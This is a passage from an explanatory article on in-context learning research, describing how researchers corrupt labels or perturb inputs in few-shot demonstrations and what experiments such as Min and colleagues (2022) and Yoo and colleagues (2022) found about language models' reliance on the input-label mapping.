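# Label noise and input perturbation in in-context demonstrations: testing how language models use examples

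## How examples in a prompt work, and how researchers alter them

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, with no retraining. To find out what a model uses in those examples, researchers give them wrong labels or add typos, then measure how far accuracy falls. The question matters in practice because including examples is still standard advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends them for steering the form of the output and for accuracy.

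### What a model does with a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Training on a large body of text sets the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities. The prompt is the text a user supplies. Software picks a likely next token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. For classification, a researcher can skip this loop and choose the permitted label with the highest probability.

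The usual vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and a question but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt adds solved examples, called demonstrations, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments. Each demonstration consists of an input and its label or answer. The number of demonstrations is k, so a prompt with 16 of them is a 16-shot prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, so any gain from the demonstrations occurs while the model processes that prompt.

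In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) use a prompt with a dozen lines in which the word "bar" follows complaints, such as one about cold soup and a rude waiter, and "foo" follows pleasant remarks. The last line is a new complaint with no label, and the model answers "bar". Nothing in its training linked "bar" to bad meals, so the link must come from the prompt.

### The four parts of a demonstration

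Here is a 4-shot prompt for sentiment classification, the task of deciding whether a text is favourable. The last line is the test question.

```
The acting was superb and the ending moved me. -> positive
A dull plot and clumsy dialogue. -> negative
I laughed from start to finish. -> positive
This film wasted two hours of my life. -> negative
A warm and clever story with lovely music. ->
```

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which reported the first large experiment with random labels, divides what such a prompt offers into four parts. The first is the kind of input text, here short film reviews in everyday English. The second is the label space, the set of possible answers shown in the demonstrations, here "positive" and "negative". The third is the input-label mapping, the rule that matches praise with "positive" and complaint with "negative". The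 fourth is the format, the repeated pattern of an input followed by a label.

A model could get the last line right without using the mapping. Film reviews often appear next to the words "positive" and "negative" in training text, so a model that has learned the connection needs only a hint that the task is sentiment. It can then rely on its prior, meaning what it would predict from training alone. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call this task recognition: the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, then applies its prior. In task learning, the model instead learns a new mapping from the pairs. They formally define pure task recognition as prediction that depends on the collection of inputs and the collection of labels, but not on which label is paired with which input. With gold labels, meaning the correct ones from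 the dataset, both routes lead to the same answer, so researchers alter the demonstrations to distinguish them.

### Six ways to alter the prompt

Three of the common alterations change only the labels. In the table, a coin toss chose each random label.

| Review | Gold | Random | Flipped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb and the ending moved me. | positive | positive | negative | foo |
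| A dull plot and clumsy dialogue. | negative | positive | positive | bar |
| I laughed from start to finish. | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| This film wasted two hours of my life. | negative | negative | positive | bar |

The other three leave the labels alone and change the reviews. With typos, made by swapping neighbouring letters, the demonstrations become:

```
The actign was superb and the ending moved me. -> positive
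A dull plot and clumsy dialouge. -> negative
I laughed from satrt to finish. -> positive
This film watsed two hours of my life. -> negative
```

With synonyms for some of the nouns:

```
The playing was superb and the finish moved me. -> positive
A dull plot and clumsy duologue. -> negative
I laughed from outset to finish. -> positive
This movie wasted two hours of my life. -> negative
```

With extra whitespace, here a doubled space at some of the word boundaries:

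```
The  acting was superb and  the ending moved me. -> positive
A dull  plot and clumsy dialogue. -> negative
I laughed from  start to  finish. -> positive
This film  wasted two hours of  my life. -> negative
```

In all six versions the test question stays as it was. The damage falls on different parts:

| Alteration | Input text | Label space | Input-label mapping | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
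| Random labels | intact | intact, if every label still turns up | destroyed | intact |
| Flipped labels | intact | intact | reversed | intact |
| Unrelated labels | intact | replaced | same grouping, new names | intact |
| Typos | spelling damaged | intact | intact | intact |
| Synonyms | wording changed | intact | intact, if the meaning survives | intact |
| Extra whitespace | spacing changed | intact | intact | intact, if the spaces fall inside the review |

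Flipping labels is simple with two classes. For more than two, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) defines it as a permutation φ of the label set, so that each demonstration pairs the input x with φ(y) instead of its correct label y. In natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the paper's φ changes "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction", and "contradiction" to "entailment", so every label is wrong in a consistent way.

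Unrelated labels need care because experiments that use them can look alike but test different things. The "foo" and "bar" version above follows *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) in giving all praise one word and all complaints the other. This leaves a consistent rule that the model can infer only from the demonstrations. Min and colleagues instead paired random English words with the inputs at random, which removes both the label space and the mapping. A label that looks meaningless may also carry an association. For example, Pan and colleagues found that a model's prior tends to link the digit "0" with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

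Studies also differ in how they alter the inputs. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, swap two adjacent characters in a token with probability 0.1, and replace each noun or verb with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database, with probability 0.2. They set the second rate higher so that both alterations affect a similar number of tokens. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead alters one character in each of 5% to 30% of the words. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 text alterations, complains that "typos" can mean different edits in different studies, and that this makes their robustness figures hard to compare.

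A misspelling that a human reader barely notices can matter to a model because it changes the tokens. Swapping two letters can break a familiar word into rare fragments, and doubling a space also changes the token sequence. Synonyms carry the further risk of not fitting the sentence. For example, Zheng and Saparov's procedure produced "She eats three repasts per day". Tran had a language model judge whether altered texts kept their meaning. It judged that they did in every case for layout edits, which include doubled spaces, and in 74% of cases for word-level edits, which include typos and synonyms. These figures are rough because the test corpus had only six texts, but one would expect layout edits to preserve meaning more often.

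Researchers can also alter only some of the demonstrations. The perturbation ratio is the share they alter. Zheng and Saparov, for instance, altered 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 of 8 demonstrations.

### How much of the rule random labels leave behind

Some random labels are correct by chance. If a task has C classes and each label is equally likely to be drawn, a demonstration keeps its correct label with probability 1/C. With two classes and 16 demonstrations, the number Min and colleagues used, about 8 labels are correct.

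Individual prompts scatter around that average. The number of correct labels follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of 12 or more is

(1820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 ≈ 3.8%,

where the terms in brackets count the ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right. By symmetry, another 3.8% of prompts have 4 or fewer right. So roughly one prompt in thirteen leans clearly towards the correct rule or towards its reverse. Averaging over several draws dampens these accidents without excluding them. Min and colleagues used five random draws for most of their models, and over five independent draws the chance that at least one has 12 or more correct labels is about 18%.

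On average, random labels follow no rule, since any review, favourable or not, is as likely to be labelled "negative" as "positive". Flipped labels consistently follow the wrong rule, so someone who knew how the researcher had made the prompt could recover every gold label from them, but none from random labels. Treating flipped labels as just a stronger form of noise is therefore misleading. As the share of correct labels in a two-class prompt falls from 100% to 50%, the evidence for the right rule shrinks to zero, and below 50% the labels increasingly support the opposite rule. Accordingly, Wei and colleagues, who flipped a growing share of the labels, treat 50% flipped as equivalent to random labels.

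With five equally likely labels, only about 3 of 16 randomly labelled examples stay correct, so random labels introduce more errors than in a two-class task. All-wrong labels also differ from flipped labels when there are three or more classes. Min and colleagues build a prompt with no correct labels by drawing each wrong label from the remaining classes, so two unfavourable reviews can get different wrong labels.

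Min and colleagues also tried drawing random labels in proportion to how common each class is. The expected share of correct labels is then the sum of the squared class frequencies, which is higher when the classes are uneven. In a dataset that is 90% "negative" and 10% "positive", it is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%.

When a task has two labels and the prompt has few demonstrations, randomly assigned labels can all be the same by chance. This happens in one case out of eight with four demonstrations, in about 0.8% of cases with eight, and almost never with sixteen. The prompt then omits one of the possible labels, in addition to disrupting the mapping from inputs to labels, and accuracy can fall sharply. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on distinguishing descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, using eight demonstrations that all had the same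 label. On test items from the class whose label was missing, accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% when the prompt contained both labels equally often.

### What the altered prompt is compared with

As in any controlled experiment, researchers alter one part of the demonstrations and attribute the change in accuracy to that part. They keep the rest of the demonstrations, their order, and the test questions that follow them the same.

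To interpret a model's accuracy with altered demonstrations, researchers need three other figures: its accuracy with clean demonstrations, its zero-shot accuracy, and the accuracy expected from guessing. Suppose a model scores 80% with clean demonstrations and 60% zero-shot on a balanced two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. If it scores 78% with random labels, the demonstrations keep 18 of the 20 points they had added over zero-shot, so most of their benefit did not depend on correct labels. A score of 60% would mean that the altered demonstrations were no better than none, and a score near 50% would mean that the model had stopped doing the task.

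Wei and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but not the answers to the test questions, so a model that follows the demonstrations gets those questions wrong. A score below chance is therefore evidence that the model is following the flipped labels. A model that scores 80% with gold labels would score 20% if it followed the reversed rule perfectly, and would stay near 80% if it ignored the labels and relied on its prior.

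Zero-shot baselines differ between studies. The zero-shot prompts of Brown and colleagues include an instruction in plain language, whereas Min and colleagues by default use minimal templates with little beyond the input itself. A bare prompt is a weaker baseline, so demonstrations with spoiled labels outperform it more easily. The number of demonstrations, k, also varies. Min and colleagues use 16 in total, while Wei and colleagues use 16 per class, or 32 in a two-class task.

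Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Tran swapped easily confused words such as "their" and "there" in zero-shot science questions. Each model's accuracy stayed almost the same, but about fifty of its answers changed.

### Direct and channel scoring

There are two ways to turn a model's probabilities into a choice of label. Let x be the test input, y a candidate label, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) the demonstrations.

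Direct scoring: choose the y that maximises P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

Channel scoring: choose the y that maximises P(x | y₁, x₁, …, yₖ, xₖ, y).

Direct scoring picks the label that is most probable after the review. Channel scoring puts each label before its review and picks the label that makes the test review most probable. For the prompt above, it compares the probability of "A warm and clever story with lovely music" after "positive" with its probability after "negative". Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, derive the method from Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y)P(y)/P(x). P(x) is the same for every label, so if all labels are equally likely beforehand, only P(x | y) needs to be compared.

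The choice between direct and channel scoring can determine how far corrupted labels can lower a model's accuracy. In their 2021 experiments, GPT-2 Large, a small model by later standards, classified film-review sentences with 16 correctly labeled demonstrations. Its accuracy averaged 58.9% under direct scoring, below its zero-shot score of 63.0% and not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Under channel scoring, it averaged 85.0%. Corrupted labels could hardly have lowered the direct score much, because even correct labels had not raised it above the zero-shot score. The two methods also use unfamiliar labels differently, since direct scoring requires the model to produce the label, while channel scoring only requires it to condition on the label.

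## Random labels on sixteen demonstrations: the 2022 experiment

In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues compared prompts with gold labels, prompts with random labels, and prompts with no demonstrations. Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by an average of only 2.6 percentage points in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice. The result was counter-intuitive because, as Min and co-authors point out in a post for the Stanford AI Lab, random labels leave nothing to learn in ordinary supervised learning, where a program adjusts its weights to fit labelled examples.

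### Models, datasets and scores

The experiment covered six models, each with direct and channel scoring. The paper counts these combinations as twelve models.

| Model | Parameters | Datasets | Random draws of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 26 | 5 |
| MetaICL | 774 million | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 26 | 5 |
| fairseq 6.7B | 6.7 billion | 26 | 5 |
| fairseq 13B | 13 billion | 6 | 3 |
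| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 6 | 3 |

MetaICL is GPT-2 Large with extra training on prompts made of demonstrations. GPT-3 here means the base version, without training to follow instructions, and its size is the authors' assumption. The authors tested the two largest models on only three classification and three multiple-choice datasets because resources were limited.

Sixteen of the 26 datasets are classification tasks. Seven of these concern hate speech or a tweet's stance on a topic such as atheism, five are natural language inference, two are sentiment analysis, and two are paraphrase detection. The other ten are multiple choice, with questions to answer or sentences to complete. For these, a demonstration's "label" is its answer, and a random label is picked at random from the options for that question. In one science question, the options for what creates a valley are feet, rock, water and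 sand, so a random label has a one-in-four chance of being right.

The researchers drew the k = 16 demonstrations in each prompt uniformly at random from the training data. They averaged the scores over the draws for each dataset, then over datasets.

The experiment measures accuracy on multiple-choice tasks and macro-F1 on classification tasks, because macro-F1 is better suited to datasets with uneven classes. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the model is right when it uses that label) and recall (the share of the class's members it labels correctly). Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On a two-class dataset that is 90% "negative", a model that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 90% but a macro-F1 of 47%.

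### The fall with random labels

The fall was between 0 and 5 points for nearly every model, and random labels generally still gave clearly better scores than no demonstrations. Whether this fall is small depends on how much the demonstrations had added. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, had already tested GPT-2 Large on the same 26 datasets, with the same draws of demonstrations. Sixteen gold demonstrations raised its average score from 34.8 to 38.2 with direct scoring, and from 36.5 to 43.1 with channel scoring. If random labels lowered such a model's score by 2 points, they would remove more than half of the benefit under direct scoring but less than a third under channel scoring.

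Four of the twelve combinations are weak evidence for other reasons. In classification with direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and fairseq 6.7B did not significantly beat random guessing on many datasets, so their performance had little room to fall. With channel scoring, fairseq 13B did significantly better with no demonstrations than with gold ones, so there was no benefit that random labels could reduce. Min and colleagues acknowledge both problems in a footnote and give these combinations less weight in the rest of their analysis.

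Drawing the random labels in proportion to class frequencies narrowed the gap between gold and random labels. In classification with channel scoring, the gap shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points for GPT-J and from 1.9 to 1.3 points for MetaICL. Part of the change may reflect the larger share of correct labels, but the prompt also shows the labels in realistic proportions, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

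### From all correct labels to all wrong

A prompt with random labels still contains some correct ones, and a model might be relying on those. To check, Min and colleagues set the share of correct labels to 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%, which is 16, 12, 8, 4 or 0 of the 16 demonstrations. They tested MetaICL and GPT-J on nine datasets, using channel scoring for the five classification tasks and direct scoring for the four multiple-choice tasks.

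With every label wrong, MetaICL kept 92% of its improvement over zero-shot in classification and 100% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. But GPT-J's classification score dropped as the share of wrong labels rose. With all labels wrong, it had lost nearly 10 points, though it still beat its zero-shot score.

The first version of the paper called this last case an outlier, which seems too dismissive. The test covered only two models, and MetaICL had special training, so GPT-J is the better guide to how ordinary language models behave in classification. Three of the five classification tasks also have only two labels, so a prompt with every label wrong consistently shows the reverse of the correct rule. GPT-J did not fully follow that reversed rule, or its score would have collapsed, but the labels evidently had some influence on its answers.

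The multiple-choice results are less surprising than they look, because each question has its own options. In sentiment classification, "positive" means the same thing in every demonstration, so a model can infer a rule from the pairs. A model shown a multiple-choice demonstration in which sand creates valleys learns almost nothing about what blocks sunshine, whether or not the answer is true. Wrong answers therefore remove little information about how inputs map to labels, though they do hint that wrong answers are wanted.

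The gap between correct and random labels changed little with the number of demonstrations. At k = 4, 8, 16 and 32, random labels lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points, except in classification at k = 4. There the drop was 4.4 points, which the paper attributes to the high variance of such short prompts. For classification, however, this test used only MetaICL with channel scoring, and MetaICL is unusually insensitive to labels.

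Scores also rose little beyond eight demonstrations, whether the labels were gold or random. In supervised learning, more data usually helps a great deal at this stage. Min and colleagues suggest that extra examples mainly help a learner work out the input-label mapping, while a few are enough to convey the label words, the kind of text and the format. If the model does not use the mapping, extra examples add little. In the MetaICL paper, Min and colleagues suspected that a similar plateau near 16 demonstrations occurred because the model's limited prompt length made it hard to fit more examples in. Both explanations could be true, and we cannot tell from the flat curve alone.

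Random labels also lowered scores only slightly when the researchers replaced their minimal templates with hand-written ones, such as one that turns a paraphrase task into a true-or-false question. The hand-written templates did not always give higher scores than the minimal ones.

### Altering the other parts

If the mapping contributes little, the benefit of demonstrations must come from elsewhere, so Min and colleagues altered the other three parts of a demonstration: the input text, the label space and the format. The table shows the versions with examples from a financial-news dataset, whose labels are "positive", "neutral" and "negative".

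| Version | Example | Input text | Label space | Mapping | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → neutral | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Random labels | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → negative | kept | kept | removed | kept |
| Inputs from another corpus | Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition. → neutral | removed | kept | removed | kept |
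| Random English words | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. → wave | kept | removed | removed | kept |
| Inputs only | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | kept | removed | removed | removed |
| Labels only | neutral | removed | kept | removed | removed |

To measure what the input text contributes, the researchers kept the labels random and replaced the inputs with random sentences from a large collection of web news, each about as long as the test input. Compared with the random-label prompt, which differs only in its inputs, scores fell a further 3 to 16 points for GPT-J with either scoring method and for MetaICL with channel scoring. They hardly changed for MetaICL with direct scoring. In multiple choice, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse than it did with no demonstrations.

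So a model benefits from seeing text of the kind it is about to classify, even when the labels beside it are meaningless. The paper's explanation is that familiar text brings the task closer to language modelling, which means predicting the next word from similar text before it. This fits channel scoring particularly well, because there the model has to predict the test input itself, which is easier after examples of similar writing.

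**Random English words as labels.** To measure what the label space contributes, "Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" kept the inputs and replaced the labels with ordinary words such as "wave" and "unanimity". It drew as many words as the task had labels, from a list of 61,569, and paired them with the inputs at random. With direct scoring, this lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the real label set. With channel scoring, scores fell by 0 to 2 points and sometimes rose. The difference makes sense because only direct scoring requires the model to produce a label, and the prompt no longer shows the real labels.

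The loss under direct scoring may overstate how much a model gains from seeing the right labels, though, because a prompt full of "wave" and "unanimity" both omits the real labels and steers the model toward wrong ones. Liu later found that this second effect can be strong in small models. After demonstrations with five nonsense words as labels, 42–67% of the probability for the next word went to those words, and less than 0.2% went to the real label "dog".

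Multiple-choice scores fell too, even though multiple choice has no fixed set of labels. The authors suggest this is because the answers in a dataset still resemble one another, so a few examples show what sort of answer to expect. In one science dataset, for instance, many answers are objects such as bolts and screws.

Of the last two versions, one lists the 16 inputs without labels, and the other lists 16 labels without inputs. Both scored close to prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. Each version has a counterpart that fills the gap with irrelevant material. When each random label followed an unrelated news sentence, MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of the benefit in classification and 82% in multiple choice. Without the sentences, it did significantly worse. The sentences contain no information about the task, so they must help by completing the pattern of an input followed by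 a label.

Replacing the labels with random English words had a similar effect under channel scoring. With the genuine inputs still in place, MetaICL kept 82% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification and 86% in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 87% and 75%. Removing the words made the scores significantly worse. The paper suggests that a sequence of pairs triggers the model to continue in the same form, so that it completes the test question with a label.

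The four parts are not fully independent. In another variant, Min and colleagues used the test input itself as the input of every demonstration, each time with a random label. The input text could hardly be more relevant and all the real labels were available, yet this prompt did significantly worse than most of the others. Their explanation is that a sentence repeated 16 times looks like a separator between labels rather than an input, so changing the text also damaged the format.

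### Why MetaICL barely reacts to labels

An ordinary language model learns in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. MetaICL gets explicit practice. At each training step, a program picks one task from a large collection and draws k + 1 solved examples from it. The model sees the first k with their labels, then the input of the last one, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of its correct label:

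maximise P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁).

In the channel version, each label comes before its input, and the model learns to predict the last input instead of its label. The random-label experiment reused 26 target datasets from a 2021 setting in which the model trained on 61 other tasks. Min and colleagues found that training on these tasks raised the average score with 16 demonstrations from 38.2 to 43.3 for direct scoring and from 43.1 to 49.1 for channel scoring. The channel version slightly outscored GPT-J, a model eight times its size.

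One might expect a model with so much practice to pay close attention to the labels. The 2021 paper describes it as learning to recover the meaning of a task from the examples. Yet random labels cost MetaICL only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than any other model. (The appendix of the 2022 paper gives a gap of 1.9 points for MetaICL in classification with channel scoring, and does not explain the discrepancy. That is still well below the 5.0 points for GPT-J.)

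Min and colleagues hypothesise that MetaICL's extra training teaches the model to use the easiest parts of a demonstration and ignore the rest. The format is easy to use, and so is the kind of text the model has to generate, which is the label under direct scoring and the input under channel scoring. The mapping is harder because using it means comparing many pairs. The results fit this hypothesis closely, as the mapping had little influence on MetaICL under either scoring method. The input text also had little influence under direct scoring, as did the label space under channel scoring.

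The hypothesis is plausible because the training objective rewards a correct final label, however the model arrives at it. Where recognizing the task is enough to get the label right, the model gains little from checking its prior against the input-label pairs. This remains a hypothesis, because the 2022 experiment did not include a version of MetaICL trained on tasks that require the input-label mapping. The demonstrations still matter. GPT-2 Large trained on the same tasks without demonstrations, and tested without them, averaged 35.6, compared with 43.3 for MetaICL with direct scoring.

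### Two senses of learning

Min and colleagues say that whether a model learns a task from its prompt depends on how learning is defined. If it means picking up the relation between inputs and labels shown in the examples, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, since they may ignore the task in the demonstrations and rely on their prior instead. Under a broader definition, which includes adjusting to the kind of input, the possible labels and the format to make better predictions, the models do learn, because demonstrations improve their scores.

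Much of the ability must therefore already be in the model before it sees the prompt, even if its zero-shot score is poor. Anyone with unlabelled texts and a list of possible labels can pair them at random and get nearly the score that real labels would give. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* therefore argues that the usual zero-shot figure underestimates what a model can do without labelled data.

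The Stanford AI Lab post expresses the same idea in Bayesian terms. It treats a task as a concept that the model acquired in training, and the prompt as evidence about which concept applies. In symbols,

P(y | prompt) = Σ P(y | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts. Film reviews, the words "positive" and "negative" and the repeated layout all point towards sentiment classification. Random labels remove one source of evidence and add some noise, but the remaining evidence can be enough. Suppose that 8 of 16 labels in a two-class prompt are right. The usual rule and its reverse then fit the labels equally well, and the prior settles the matter in favour of the usual rule.

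This account needs an assumption that the experiment does not test. If a sentiment rule allows for 10% of labels being wrong, the probability of a particular sequence with 8 right and 8 wrong labels is 0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸, or about 4 in a billion. If the labels follow no rule at all, it is 0.5¹⁶, or about 15 in a million. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would therefore conclude that the labels were noise, unless it had initially considered this at least 3,500 times less likely than the sentiment rule. Text with randomly assigned labels is presumably rare on the internet, so a language model may well have such a prior. It may also give the labels less weight than an ideal reasoner would.

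### Limits that the authors acknowledge

The averages combine datasets with very different results. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on the financial-news dataset, and a few of the hate-speech datasets also showed sizeable gaps. Min and colleagues report this in an appendix and leave open which tasks depend on correct labels. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) soon examined this question and found much larger effects on individual datasets. Accuracy and F1 also depend only on which label the model ranks highest, so random labels could make a model much less confident without changing its score.

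The tasks were established natural-language benchmarks, so a model had probably met the input-label mapping in training. That prior knowledge doesn't help on an invented task. Min and colleagues cite a 2021 test by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned from demonstrations to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports, almost without error. The mapping did matter in that test, which is evidence against treating the narrow conclusion as a general law. Newer models can also be sensitive to the mapping on real text. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) redirected predictions about political texts by relabelling the demonstrations without changing their wording. In a reply to reviewers, Min and colleagues advised caution with problems unlike anything in the training data, and suggested that practitioners collect labelled examples and retrain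 the model for such problems.

The experiment also had no open-ended tasks, such as translation or summarising, where the model writes its own answer. The authors guessed that correct outputs might be unnecessary there too, but found this hard to test. In classification, a random label is still an ordinary label. Replacing a summary with a random one removes the mapping from input to output, but the new text may also be unlike any summary the input could have, so two parts of the demonstration change at once. Some later evidence from speech goes against the authors' guess. In *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), models that take audio input received demonstrations with shuffled labels. The models still answered in the right format, and tasks with two or four possible labels suffered little, but transcription got worse.

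## The random-label test repeated across datasets and models

Later in 2022, Kang Min Yoo, Junyeob Kim and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* and found much larger drops in performance. They kept the basic design of 16 demonstrations, minimal templates and five random draws, and applied it to 17 classification datasets. Their main models were GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters. They mostly used direct scoring, and they reported accuracy instead of macro-F1.

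On average, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of labels that Yoo and colleagues made wrong. They conclude that the input-label mapping matters more than the earlier averages suggested. Their full results support this for some datasets, but for others, much of the drop seems to come from a change in how often each label appears in the prompt.

### Two measures of how much correct labels matter

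The first measure, sensitivity, is the slope of a straight line fitted to accuracy:

y = β₀ + β₁s,

where y is accuracy, s is the share of correct labels and β₁ is the sensitivity. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, GPT-J gave these results:

| Share of correct labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 61.7% | 59.4% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

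The average of s is 0.5, so the least-squares slope is

β₁ = Σ(s − 0.5)y / Σ(s − 0.5)² = 0.240 / 0.625 ≈ 0.38.

On this line, going from all-correct to half-correct labels gives a drop of 19 points. The actual drop was 31 points, because the results do not lie neatly on a line.

Across all 17 datasets the slope was 0.309 for GPT-J and 0.300 for GPT-NeoX. At a slope of 0.309, going from all-correct to half-correct labels lowers performance by about 15 points.

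The second measure is the Ground-truth Label Effect Ratio, which compares the loss from random labels with the benefit of gold demonstrations:

ratio = (gold − random) / (gold − zero-shot).

A ratio of 0 means random labels work as well as gold ones, and a ratio of 1 means they work no better than no demonstrations. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, GPT-J scored 49.2% with gold labels, 28.1% with random labels and 21.6% zero-shot. The ratio is 21.2 / 27.6 ≈ 0.77, so random labels removed about three quarters of the benefit.

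The ratio is unreliable when the gold and zero-shot scores are close. On RTE, a natural language inference dataset, the scores were 53.72% with gold labels, 51.05% with random labels and 52.71% zero-shot, so the ratio is 2.67 / 1.01 ≈ 2.6. Yoo and colleagues clip the ratio to between 0 and 1, so a drop of less than three points counts as the largest possible effect. If gold demonstrations do worse than no demonstrations, the denominator is negative, and clipping can produce a 0 even when random labels lower the score substantially.

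The next table gives GPT-J's accuracy on six of the datasets, with slopes and unclipped ratios calculated from the paper's full results. Shuffled labels are the gold labels of the same 16 demonstrations, randomly reassigned among them.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Gold | Random | Shuffled | Slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 75.5 | 90.3 | 53.6 | 64.0 | 0.38 | 2.48 |
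| TREC (question types) | 21.6 | 49.2 | 28.1 | 30.4 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| RTE (inference) | 52.7 | 53.7 | 51.1 | 53.6 | 0.10 | 2.64 |
| WNLI (inference) | 56.3 | 46.8 | 46.5 | 49.6 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Hate speech on a forum | 89.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 87.7 | 0.72 | −1.83 |
| Ethos (hate speech about race) | 32.2 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

The forum dataset has the steepest slope but a clipped ratio of 0. The paper's text gives its slope as 0.815, but the tabulated accuracies imply 0.72 for GPT-J and 0.75 for GPT-NeoX. The lowest slopes are slightly negative, meaning that accuracy rose a little as the labels got worse. WNLI has only 71 test items, so its small negative slope is probably due to chance.

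### Why the drop was larger than before

A single average hides this spread and also depends on the experiment's settings. Yoo and colleagues plot two versions of the experiment side by side. One follows an analysis from the original experiment and uses channel scoring, macro-F1 and five classification datasets. The other uses direct scoring, accuracy and all 17 datasets, and its results are far more sensitive to wrong labels. Because all three settings change at once, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

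The full results allow an estimate of the metric's effect. Averaged over datasets, random labels lowered GPT-J's accuracy by 18.7 points and its macro-F1 by 13.1. These averages leave out one dataset, on attitudes to feminism, because its row repeats the figures for medical questions. The choice of metric therefore accounts for a good part of the difference from the original experiment, but 13 points is still well above the drops of 0 to 5 points found there.

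On the Ethos race dataset, replacing gold labels with random ones lowered GPT-J's accuracy from 78.2% to 55.2% but barely changed its macro-F1, which went from 43.9 to 43.5. A classifier that always gives the more common answer would get exactly the gold-label scores, so GPT-J was evidently not telling the comments apart at all with gold labels. Random labels made the two answers about equally frequent in the prompt, and the model presumably began to give the rarer one more often. This lowered its accuracy, without any loss of ability, because the common answer was still correct for most of the test set.

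Shuffling the labels is a useful check because it keeps their frequencies and changes only which input each label is paired with. It lowered GPT-J's accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 18.7 for random labels. On datasets with uneven class sizes, many shuffled labels are still correct by chance, but they carry no information about which inputs belong to which class. There were signs of the same effect in the original experiment, where random labels did less harm when the researchers drew them in realistic proportions.

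Yoo and colleagues suspected this problem and reran the uneven hate-speech datasets with equal numbers of each label in the prompt. The average slope was 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX. With ordinary demonstrations, their tables imply slopes of about 0.58 and 0.63 on the four datasets they name. Label frequencies would therefore explain roughly half of the effect for GPT-J and more than two thirds for GPT-NeoX. The rest is evidence that the mapping matters, but the best evidence comes from datasets like SST-2, TREC and financial news, where even shuffling the labels lowered GPT-J's score by 19 to 26 points.

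Channel scoring gave lower slopes than direct scoring for both models, at similar accuracy. The researchers think this is because a channel model has to predict a whole sentence, and its prior influences a long text more than the demonstrations do. They also left out the original experiment's step of adjusting scores for label length.

Finally, results on single datasets are noisy. With GPT-NeoX on SST-2, random labels gave 84.9% and a prompt with exactly half of the labels correct gave 70.8%. On a two-class task, these prompts contain the same number of correct labels on average, so their scores should be similar. The standard deviations over five draws were about 11 points. This noise makes it risky to draw strong conclusions from the fact that random labels lowered GPT-J's score on this dataset by 37 points and GPT-NeoX's by only 3.

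### What makes a model more sensitive

Sensitivity to labels depends on how hard the task is, which Yoo and colleagues measured as accuracy with gold labels minus chance accuracy. On the datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models struggled to do meaningfully better than chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. Including these datasets lowers the average slope, which makes labels look less important than they are on tasks the models can do.

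For their follow-up tests, the researchers therefore chose eight datasets on which the models did relatively well. The selection was not very strict, since GPT-J scored only 54% and 51% with gold labels on two of them, RTE and a set of paired medical questions. They then varied one part of the method at a time:

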